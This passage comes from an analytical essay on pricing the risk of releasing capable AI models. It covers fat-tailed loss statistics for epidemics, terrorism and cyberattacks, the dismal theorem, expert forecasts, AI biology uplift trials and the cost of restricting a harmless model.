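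That 0.26% is not reliable either. The same inputs imply that about seven attacks a year would cost $3 billion or more without AI. Halstead and Righetti found only two worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, and they think those may be the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Anterola and colleagues had to make their inputs add up to $500 billion, but a total can be about right even when the number of very large attacks is badly wrong.

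## Why rare, very large losses dominate the average

Miscounting very large attacks matters because a few of them can account for most of the expected harm. When they do, the average of past losses is usually below the true expected loss, and it jumps when a very large loss occurs.

### The Pareto distribution

Statisticians often describe large losses with the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss it covers, the chance that a loss is larger than x is

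Pr(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The tail exponent α (alpha) controls how fast this chance falls as losses grow, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. With an exponent of 1, losses above $10 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $1 billion. With 1.5 they are about a thirtieth as common, and with 0.5 about a third.

If α is greater than 1, the mean is

mean loss = m × α / (α − 1)

An exponent of 1.5 gives a mean of three times the minimum loss, and an exponent of 1.1 gives 11 times. The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or below, because each tenfold increase in size then makes losses at most ten times rarer. Losses of $10 billion to $100 billion therefore add at least as much to the average as losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, and the same is true of each larger tenfold range, with no upper limit.

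Small errors in the exponent therefore cause large errors in the mean. The usual estimate of α from n losses has a standard error of about α/√n. If an analyst estimates α at 1.1 from 50 losses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the mean could be anywhere from about 3.5 times the minimum loss to infinity.

Averaging the 50 losses doesn't solve the problem. When α is 1.1, half of the mean comes from losses more than 1,000 times the minimum, and only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. Even a record of 100 losses has only a 5% chance of containing one. When α is 1.5, half of the mean comes from the largest eighth of losses, and a record of 100 would include about a dozen of them.

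### What a ceiling does

An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll is finite. Estimates of that mean can still depend heavily on the maximum death toll the analyst assumes.

Suppose an epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, α is 0.5, and the analyst rules out death tolls above some ceiling. For this exponent the formula is simple:

mean deaths = √(minimum × ceiling)

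A ceiling of 100 million deaths gives a mean of 1.0 million, a ceiling of 1 billion gives about 3.2 million, and a ceiling of about 8 billion, the whole world population, gives 8.9 million. Each mean roughly doubles if the analyst counts larger epidemics as killing exactly the ceiling number instead of ruling them out.

With the 1 billion ceiling, fewer than 1% of epidemics kill more than 100 million people, but those epidemics account for over two thirds of the mean. Historical records contain too few of them to show how common they are.

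Righetti faced this problem when choosing the average death toll for the bioterrorism model. Most sources gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Righetti used 2.5 million. Using the lower range instead would reduce the expected deaths, and therefore B, by 56% to 84%.

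Natural epidemics may not be the right guide to the worst deliberate ones. Forecasters whom Righetti surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than history implies, perhaps because such a virus is hard to design. Righetti thinks the mildest outcomes are also less likely, because attackers are trying to cause harm. The lower chance of extreme epidemics affects the mean more, since the mildest epidemics contribute almost nothing to it.

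### Epidemics since 429 BC

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including usable death tolls for 182. They defined intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population and fitted it with a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a Pareto tail but a more flexible shape for smaller events. The tail exponent was 0.71. Because old death tolls are unreliable, they refitted the curve 10,000 times, each time randomly changing every intensity by up to 50%. This made little difference to the results.

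The exponent describes epidemics without modern medicine. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had begun to cut them short. The exponent also describes intensity rather than total deaths, so Righetti had to assume that each epidemic lasts two years to convert intensity into total deaths.

Even if we knew the exponent exactly, we couldn't use it to work out how often epidemics start. The number per year varied ninefold in this record. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu was a once-in-91-years event at the time and is a once-in-400-years event now. If new diseases emerged three times as often, it would be a once-in-127-years event.

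Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied total deaths from 72 epidemics, going back to the plague of Athens in 429 BC. Three of them, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu, caused nearly three quarters of all the deaths.

"Tail risk of contagious diseases" caps an epidemic's possible death toll at the world's population, 7.7 billion. It stretches the scale of death tolls so that this cap moves to infinity, fits a curve with no upper limit, and converts the result back. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the exponent on the stretched scale was about 0.62. After conversion, the mean for all 72 epidemics was 7 million deaths, compared with a simple average of 4.9 million.

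They too tested the effect of bad data. When they changed each death toll by up to 20%, or deleted up to seven epidemics at random, the data still implied an infinite mean before the ceiling was applied. But 20% is a mild test, since estimates for the 1918 flu alone range from 17 million to 100 million deaths. They say their conclusions also hold with the low and high estimates.

Random deletion doesn't address the most likely bias in old records, which is that chroniclers recorded the great plagues and ignored lesser ones. Only 11 of the 72 epidemics began before 1485. If medium-sized epidemics are missing from the earlier centuries, the tail looks fatter than it was. Recent entries can also be wrong. The table dates from April 2020 and lists 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, but the eventual toll was more than 100 times higher.

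The fit is also uncertain. It uses only about 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb's reported standard error allows an exponent from about 0.4 to 1.7. They acknowledge that more data could lead to a finite estimate of the mean even without a ceiling.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. A log-normal always has a finite mean. It fitted the full data set significantly better than a Pareto curve did, and the Pareto curve matched it only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. The Pareto exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the minimum death toll for inclusion, as happens when one fits a Pareto curve to log-normal data.

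Corral's objection is good, but a finite mean can still be large. The log-normal curve Corral fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths, five times the simple average. Ruling out death tolls above the world's population lowers it to about 11 million, still more than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million. The estimate of B depends less on whether the mean is infinite in theory than on how far the analyst trusts a curve beyond the largest event on record.

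Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that nobody should base decisions about pandemics on the expected average. That is sound advice for deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, where the worst case matters most. But a company comparing B with the cost of a restriction needs some kind of average, and Cirillo and Taleb calculate one themselves. It would help if analysts calculated B with several ceilings and stated how much of each total comes from events larger than any in the record.

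### Terrorist attacks

Data on terrorism are more recent and much more plentiful. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least 10 people, it reports an exponent of 2.4 for the probability density, the relative frequency of each exact size. Subtracting 1 gives a tail exponent of 1.4, which can be compared with the others here and implies a mean of 35 deaths per attack of at least that size. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, have a fatter tail, with an exponent of about 0.93.

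Clauset and Woodard then tested whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were an outlier. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, from the data. The largest remaining attack killed about 500. They then fitted three kinds of curve to thousands of random resamples of the remaining data. With a Pareto tail, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York over the 40 years was about 30%, or 35% when they let the starting point of the tail vary. It was 19% with a stretched exponential curve and 11% with a log-normal one.

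All three curves fit the data acceptably, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish between them. Yet their estimates differ by a factor of three for an attack less than six times as large as the next largest. For an attack that killed a million people, the estimates would differ far more.

In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied to other statisticians, several of whom had suggested more flexible curves. They preferred the Pareto tail partly because researchers had published explanations of how terrorism could produce one, and partly because flexible curves can fit noise when there are few large events. They also conceded that there is no clear statistical answer to where the tail begins. Raising the cut-off removes data, so fits with different cut-offs use different samples.

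### Cyber losses

Most studies of cyber losses find exponents below 1, though they measure different things. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) counted the personal identities lost in each incident. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) did a similar count for 1,713 US breaches of at least 10,000 records each. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies of monetary losses by Martin Eling and co-authors. The most recent work, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), counts the organizations that each incident affected.

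| Study | What it measured | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per incident | 0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per hack, before 2007 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per hack, after 2015 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Eling and co-authors | Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Organizations affected per incident, 2020 to 2024 | 0.74 |

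The falling exponent for hacks is disputed. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) argued that the tail for data breaches in general was not getting fatter. Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail was getting fatter for hacks but not for lost devices or accidental disclosures, so combining all breaches could hide the trend.

The size of a breach also has a ceiling, because nobody can steal more records than a database holds. For recent hacks, Wheatley and colleagues found that a Pareto curve with a ceiling fits significantly better than one without, and about as well as a log-normal. The earlier *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) calculated a mean of 3.1 million records per large breach, using an exponent of 0.47 and a ceiling of 152 million records. The largest breach in the 2019 data was 3 billion records, about 20 times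 that ceiling.

#### From records to dollars

B must be in dollars, and the cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of records. If cost is proportional to the number of records raised to the power b, the tail exponent for cost is α/b. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of b of 0.76, from breaches of moderate size, and another of 0.3, from data that include larger ones. If α is 0.35, the exponent for cost is 0.46 with the first estimate and 1.17 with the second. Without a ceiling on cost, the same hacks would therefore have an infinite mean cost under the first estimate and a finite one under the second.

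Studies of financial losses also disagree about whether the mean is finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) looked at losses from 2008 to 2020 and found mostly infinite means, regardless of industry or type of incident. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which used complaints to the French police, found a finite mean.

The source of the data may explain part of this, because small losses often go unreported while large ones make the news. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* criticizes earlier studies for relying on public databases that nobody can show to be complete or representative. In one such database, which includes only losses above $100,000, the mean loss from a data breach was $43 million and the median was $1.5 million.

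#### A $200 billion cyber event

Very large events are rare, so Henderson and colleagues studied smaller ones of the same kind. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that each hit at least two organizations. Four of these were known catastrophes, with losses of roughly $1 billion or more. They then fitted a Pareto tail to the number of victims per incident and extended it to incidents larger than any in the data.

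They took the largest incident, the 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, as a $2 billion loss. An event 100 times as large, costing $200 billion, would happen about once in 206 years, and one costing $2 trillion about once in 906 years. Averaged over those periods, the $200 billion event costs about $1 billion a year and the $2 trillion event about $2.2 billion. The rarer event adds more to the average because the exponent is below 1.

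All of these numbers are uncertain. When the researchers refitted the curve to random resamples of the data, the 206-year estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years. The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost, since the most expensive of the four catastrophes, the CrowdStrike outage, ranked third by victims. A log-normal fitted about as well as the Pareto curve, and Henderson and colleagues used the Pareto because they wanted a worst case. They also point out that victims react during an attack. When NotPetya was spreading, companies it hadn't yet reached turned off their computers, and a curve fitted to smaller incidents may miss how much such reactions limit the largest ones.

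### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more drastic conclusion from fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under the assumptions of what he called the dismal theorem, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more in the worst possible futures. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so economists estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate gives the forecast a fat tail, even if the true distribution has a thin one.
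2. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poorer. In the formula Weitzman used, its worth rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. To value an extra dollar in the future, economists multiply its worth in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. With a fat tail, the worth of the dollar rises faster than the probabilities fall, so the sum is infinite.
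4. A cost-benefit analysis has a finite answer only if someone limits how bad things can get, and the answer then depends mostly on that limit.

Suppose a dollar becomes 100 times as valuable whenever consumption falls by a factor of ten, and each tenfold fall is ten times less likely than the one before. Each fall then adds ten times as much to the expected value of a dollar as the previous one. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities shrink even more slowly.

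William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions, including an extreme aversion to very low consumption. The same formula implies that society would pay almost anything to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing all consumption, and people don't behave like that. In a later paper, he added that society would have to fail either to learn about the danger or to act on it in time.

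Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) caps how much an extra dollar can be worth. With that cap, the infinite sum disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. A fat tail is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong case for prevention, which depends more on the probability and size of the plausible disasters.

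The dismal theorem doesn't apply to B as calculated in the earlier sections. That calculation assigns the same cost to every death, and the number of deaths can't exceed the number of people. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the death of everyone alive would cost about $116,000 trillion. Because that cost is finite, multiplying it by a probability gives a finite expected loss.

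The practical difficulty remains even with linear pricing. A one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone would add $116 billion a year to expected harm, slightly more than Righetti's headline estimate for AI-assisted bioterrorism. No evidence could distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. Including extinction in B therefore makes much of the result depend on a guess, but leaving it out assumes that its probability is zero.

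### Why the values of several catastrophes don't add up

Analysts usually estimate the harm from pandemics, cyberattacks and other dangers separately and then add the results. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this method can give the wrong answer when the catastrophes are large enough to change how rich society is.

Suppose a society would permanently give up half of its consumption to avert a terrible pandemic, and also half to avert a nuclear war. It obviously wouldn't give up everything to avert both. Let w be the share of consumption it would give up. If halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, the quantities that add up in Martin and Pindyck's model are not the shares themselves but

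w / (1 − w)

For a share of one half this equals 1, so for both catastrophes together it equals 2, which means w is two thirds.

Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 45% of consumption. Either project alone passes a cost-benefit test, because society would pay up to half of consumption to avert one catastrophe. Doing both costs 45% and then 45% of what is left, or about 70%, which is more than the two thirds that society would pay to avert both. Society should therefore avert one and accept the risk of the other. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts more. The first project also makes the future safer and richer, which weakens the case for further sacrifice. When Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven threats, including a pandemic and bioterrorism, using rough, illustrative numbers, some projects that would have passed alone failed.

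For a decision about one AI model, the correction is tiny. If a society would give up 1% of consumption to avert each of two catastrophes, it would give up 1.98% to avert both, so adding the two figures is nearly right. Even the $210 billion value of B from the bioterrorism example is only about 0.2% of a year's world output. The correction would matter for a policy that gave up a large share of future growth, such as a long halt to all AI development. Governments would then have to compare that policy with everything else they could do about pandemics, war and other catastrophes, because its value depends on which of those dangers remain.

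## Estimating probabilities for attacks that have not happened

B depends on how often a catastrophe happens as well as on how bad it is. Analysts can count cases of most cybercrime, but they have no cases of terrorists starting an epidemic with an engineered virus, so they have to estimate the yearly chance of one from indirect evidence.

### What 80 quiet years rule out

If an event happens at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−r × n). The usual upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which works out at

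r ≈ 3/n

After 80 years without such an attack, the upper bound on its annual probability is about 3.7%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that biological weapons are unusual among AI risks in having even this limited check on estimates.

The bound is too loose to distinguish between Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, which are 0.15% without the AI capability and about 1% with it. Eighty years without such an epidemic are 89% likely at the lower rate and 45% likely at the higher one, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 300 years without such an epidemic, and ruling out 0.15% would take 2,000.

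Even this overstates how much we can learn from the record. Few people could have engineered a virus in 1950, and if we count only the past 20 years, the bound rises to 15% a year. We also can't learn the rate of attacks with capable AI from years without it. Even if that rate were 1% a year, there would be a 97% chance of no attack in the first three years after such a model came out.

A Bayesian analyst can get a best estimate from a record with no events, but the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, 80 years without an event give an average estimate of 1.25% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, gives more weight to low rates and halves the estimate to about 0.6%. Both are well above Righetti's 0.15%, so a figure that low has to rest on other evidence.

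### Substitutes for a record

Analysts can instead look at similar events, as Righetti does for several parameters, using cases from other fields. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. An analyst could count attacks with any biological agent, attacks by lone individuals with any weapon, or scientists who became terrorists. Each count gives a different rate, and the data can't show which comparison is right.

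Analysts can also break an attack into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one, so small differences in those chances compound. In 2006, the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn published a model whose illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years. The political scientist John Mueller instead listed 20 barriers that a nuclear terrorist would have to overcome. If the chance of overcoming each is 50%, a single attempt has about a one in a million chance of success.

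Multiplying the stage probabilities is exact only if each one is the chance of passing that stage for attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. Analysts often can't estimate those chances, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model leaves out correlation between stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of four stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. Then 33% of attackers pass all four stages, but multiplying the average pass rate of 50% across the stages gives only 6%. The product is too low because attackers who pass one stage are mostly skilled, and so are likely to pass the rest.

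*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. An analyst could avoid the mistake above by including the attacker's skill as a variable. But someone would have to supply 32 separate probabilities for a variable that depends on five yes-or-no variables.

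Researchers usually estimate the probability of an attack that has not happened by asking experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method in which experts discuss their estimates between rounds. The discussion catches misunderstandings, but it can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. The result also depends on whom the organizers choose for the panel.

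There is little evidence of how accurate such panels are. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. No biological or nuclear catastrophe followed, but insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, so it is arguable whether the predicted attack happened. Even if that were clear, one outcome could hardly show that the 50% estimate was wrong.

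Superforecasters have a track record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years and have reasonably likely answers. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 0.3% chance, about three of them should happen. Nobody has answered enough questions of this kind to check whether the true number is three or ten.

Language models can simulate experts when real ones are scarce. This is quick and cheap, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so estimates from ten simulated experts aren't independent. In SaferAI's cyber work, the models also gave lower estimates of added harm than people did, with more confidence.

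### What experts expected from better models

In 2025, Bridget Williams led the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how better AI models would change biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some of the experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, which may attract people who already take the danger seriously.

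Survey participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026.

| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
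| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute reports similar results for the generalist forecasters.

Safeguards on AI models and customer screening by DNA suppliers together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 90%. An AI company controls only the safeguards on its own model, so a calculation of B for one company should use a smaller share.

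Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken at face value, imply a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute later asked a different group of forecasters a similar question, their median was still 0.3%. The first group may have treated the virology test as a sign that AI could help people in a real laboratory, which turned out to be a separate question.

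### What the laboratory trials measured

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one done in a laboratory. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters turned off. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Righetti co-authored the 2026 study, and the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund it.

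Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

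Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped more. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. People with AI also tended to get further through each task.

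Righetti's threshold for laboratory help is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can do the work. A standard calculation from the counts above gives a change on the core tasks of between a 10-point fall and a 7-point rise. Mid-2025 models therefore probably hadn't reached the threshold, even though the control group had no AI, whereas Righetti's comparison group would have models from 2023.

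The 1.42 can also be used in Righetti's model. If AI made everyone 1.42 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, multiplying the central values would give about 1,700 extra deaths a year. The interval runs from about 1,100 fewer deaths to 6,600 more. On the same basis, Righetti's full scenario adds about 24,000 deaths a year. This estimate is rough because the trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

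AI helped novices much more in tests done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer AI can't explain the larger effect. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

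#### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The weak result in the laboratory has two explanations, with opposite implications for newer models. If novices failed because they lacked practical skill, better written advice won't help them much. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If novices failed because the advice was wrong, a more accurate model could make a large difference.

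SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models to find out why the models had not uplifted novices in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., November 2026) reported that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that accuracy had risen by 2026. SecureBio scientists had already argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., late October 2026) that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

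The transcripts are good evidence that bad advice was part of the problem, but only another trial could show how many novices would have succeeded with good advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a trial every six months, because a long trial doesn't fit a company's release schedule. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

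#### Developers' own trials

Companies test newer models, but usually by having small groups write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. With groups that small, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the result.

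Anthropic's later trials show progress but no clear breakthrough. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's results for Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures in a written virology protocol, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

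Righetti's model attributes most of the risk to people with little training, so a finding about well-resourced attackers doesn't fit into it easily. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later AI model, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on people's observations that the AI lacked good strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. These observations are useful but hard to convert into a probability.

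### How well forecasters predicted the trial

The laboratory trial had a definite result, so it also served as a test of the forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
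|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the differences were not statistically significant. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner because they know it well.

However, B depends on the change that AI makes, and the superforecasters have little advantage in predicting that. Their medians imply that AI doubles the success rate, an increase of 8 percentage points. The virologists' medians imply that AI raises it by a third, or 10 percentage points. Both groups expected a clear benefit, but the trial didn't find one. Skill at predicting how many novices will succeed may not carry over to predicting how much AI will help them.

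Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. The median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. So forecasters think a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

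### Medians and means

These surveys and Righetti report medians, but the threshold calculation requires the mean because B is an average over all the possibilities.

Suppose there are ten equally credible risk models. Nine estimate the added harm at $1 billion a year and one estimates it at $100 billion, so the median is $1 billion and the mean is $10.9 billion. A restriction that costs $5 billion a year and would prevent all the harm is worthwhile judged by the mean but not by the median. A society that faced many such choices and used the median would always refuse the restriction, and would lose more than twice as much as it saved.

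Righetti calls the 14,000 deaths a year with AI "expected" deaths, which normally refers to the mean, but the summary chart confirms that the figure is the median.

Multiplying the central values, 1.05% and 2.5 million, gives about 26,000 deaths, but this isn't the mean either, because the 1.05% is a median. The 2.5 million is close to a mean, since a log-normal curve with Righetti's range for deaths, 100,000 to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The product therefore accounts for the chance that an epidemic is unusually deadly, but not for the chance that the probability of an epidemic is much higher than 1.05%.

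For a log-normal curve, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on the width of the interval:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29 for a 90% interval

Righetti's interval with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, so σ is about 1.7 and the mean is about four times the median, or 58,000. Without AI, the same calculation gives a mean of 8,000 from a median of 2,000. The added harm is then about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 using the medians. At Righetti's $8.75 million per death, that is $435 billion a year instead of $105 billion.

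The log-normal is only an approximation, and the mean is sensitive to that choice. At this width, about half of the mean comes from outcomes above the 95th percentile, which a 90% interval leaves out. Righetti could remove the need for the approximation in this model by publishing the mean of the simulations, but that mean would still depend heavily on the highest 5% of results.

Survey researchers prefer medians because one extreme answer can shift the mean substantially. If one of the 77 forecasters had answered 20%, that answer alone would have added 0.26 percentage points to the group's mean, almost as much as the median of 0.3%. That forecaster might have been the only one who understood the danger, or might have misplaced a decimal point. Publishing the mean with and without the highest few answers would at least show how much the mean depends on them.

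### Deep uncertainty

A wide range of possible losses doesn't by itself make a decision unusually hard. An insurer doesn't know whether hurricanes will cost it $1 billion or $50 billion next year, but its analysts may largely agree on how likely each outcome is. They can calculate a mean loss, and another season of data would move their estimates in the same direction.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack between 0.005% and 0.02%, and another puts it between 0.5% and 2%. Combining their estimates into a single interval from 0.005% to 2% would make both experts look very unsure, when each is fairly confident and thinks the other is wrong.

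Estimating biological risk from AI seems much closer to the two experts' situation than to the insurer's. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly chance of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. After learning the same trial result, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. People who shared a model of the risk would not normally change their estimates in opposite directions. The dispute over practical skill is also a disagreement about the model, because it concerns which parts of an attack AI can make easier.

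The same survey gives some reason for hope, because forecasts moved noticeably closer together after people had seen the result and one another's answers. Part of this may be learning and part conformity, and the survey can't separate them. More trials would probably narrow the range further, but the models keep changing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, blame the pace of technological change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus.

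A committed Bayesian would treat deep uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by giving each expert's model a weight and using the weighted average of their probabilities. If one model implies a chance of 0.01% a year and the other 1%, equal weights give about 0.5%. A company that gives the higher model a weight of only 10% gets 0.11%, which lowers B by almost four fifths. Experts who couldn't agree on the probability are unlikely to agree on the weights, which is why some decision rules don't use probabilities at all.

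## The cost of restricting a model that is not dangerous

The $1 billion used so far for C, the cost of restriction, is an invented figure. Because the threshold is C/B, doubling C raises it as much as halving B does. A poor estimate of C can therefore make the threshold wrong even if the harm from pandemics and cyberattacks has been estimated carefully.

### What the cost includes

If a company delays a model, its users lose whatever the new model would have done better than the old one. If the company releases the model with filters, users lose the answers to harmless requests that the filters block. The filters also take staff and computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for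 general use. Anthropic lost the work those people would otherwise have done.

Restrictions can also leave software flaws unfixed, because defenders would have used the model to find them. This loss is largest when the model is dangerous. A model that can't find serious flaws is of little use to attackers or defenders, so restricting it by mistake does defenders little harm.

The simple rule assumes that C is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that restriction costs $1 billion if the model is harmless and $5 billion if it is dangerous, because defenders lose a powerful tool. With B at $20 billion, the net cost of a false negative falls from $19 billion to $15 billion, so R falls from 19 to 15 and the threshold rises from 5% to 6.25%. An analyst who set C at $5 billion in both cases would get a threshold of 25%.

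In medical research, a model that knows a lot about viruses can help people design treatments as well as weapons. Because filters are imprecise, they can also block ordinary health questions that a harmless model could have answered.

### Deaths caused by delay

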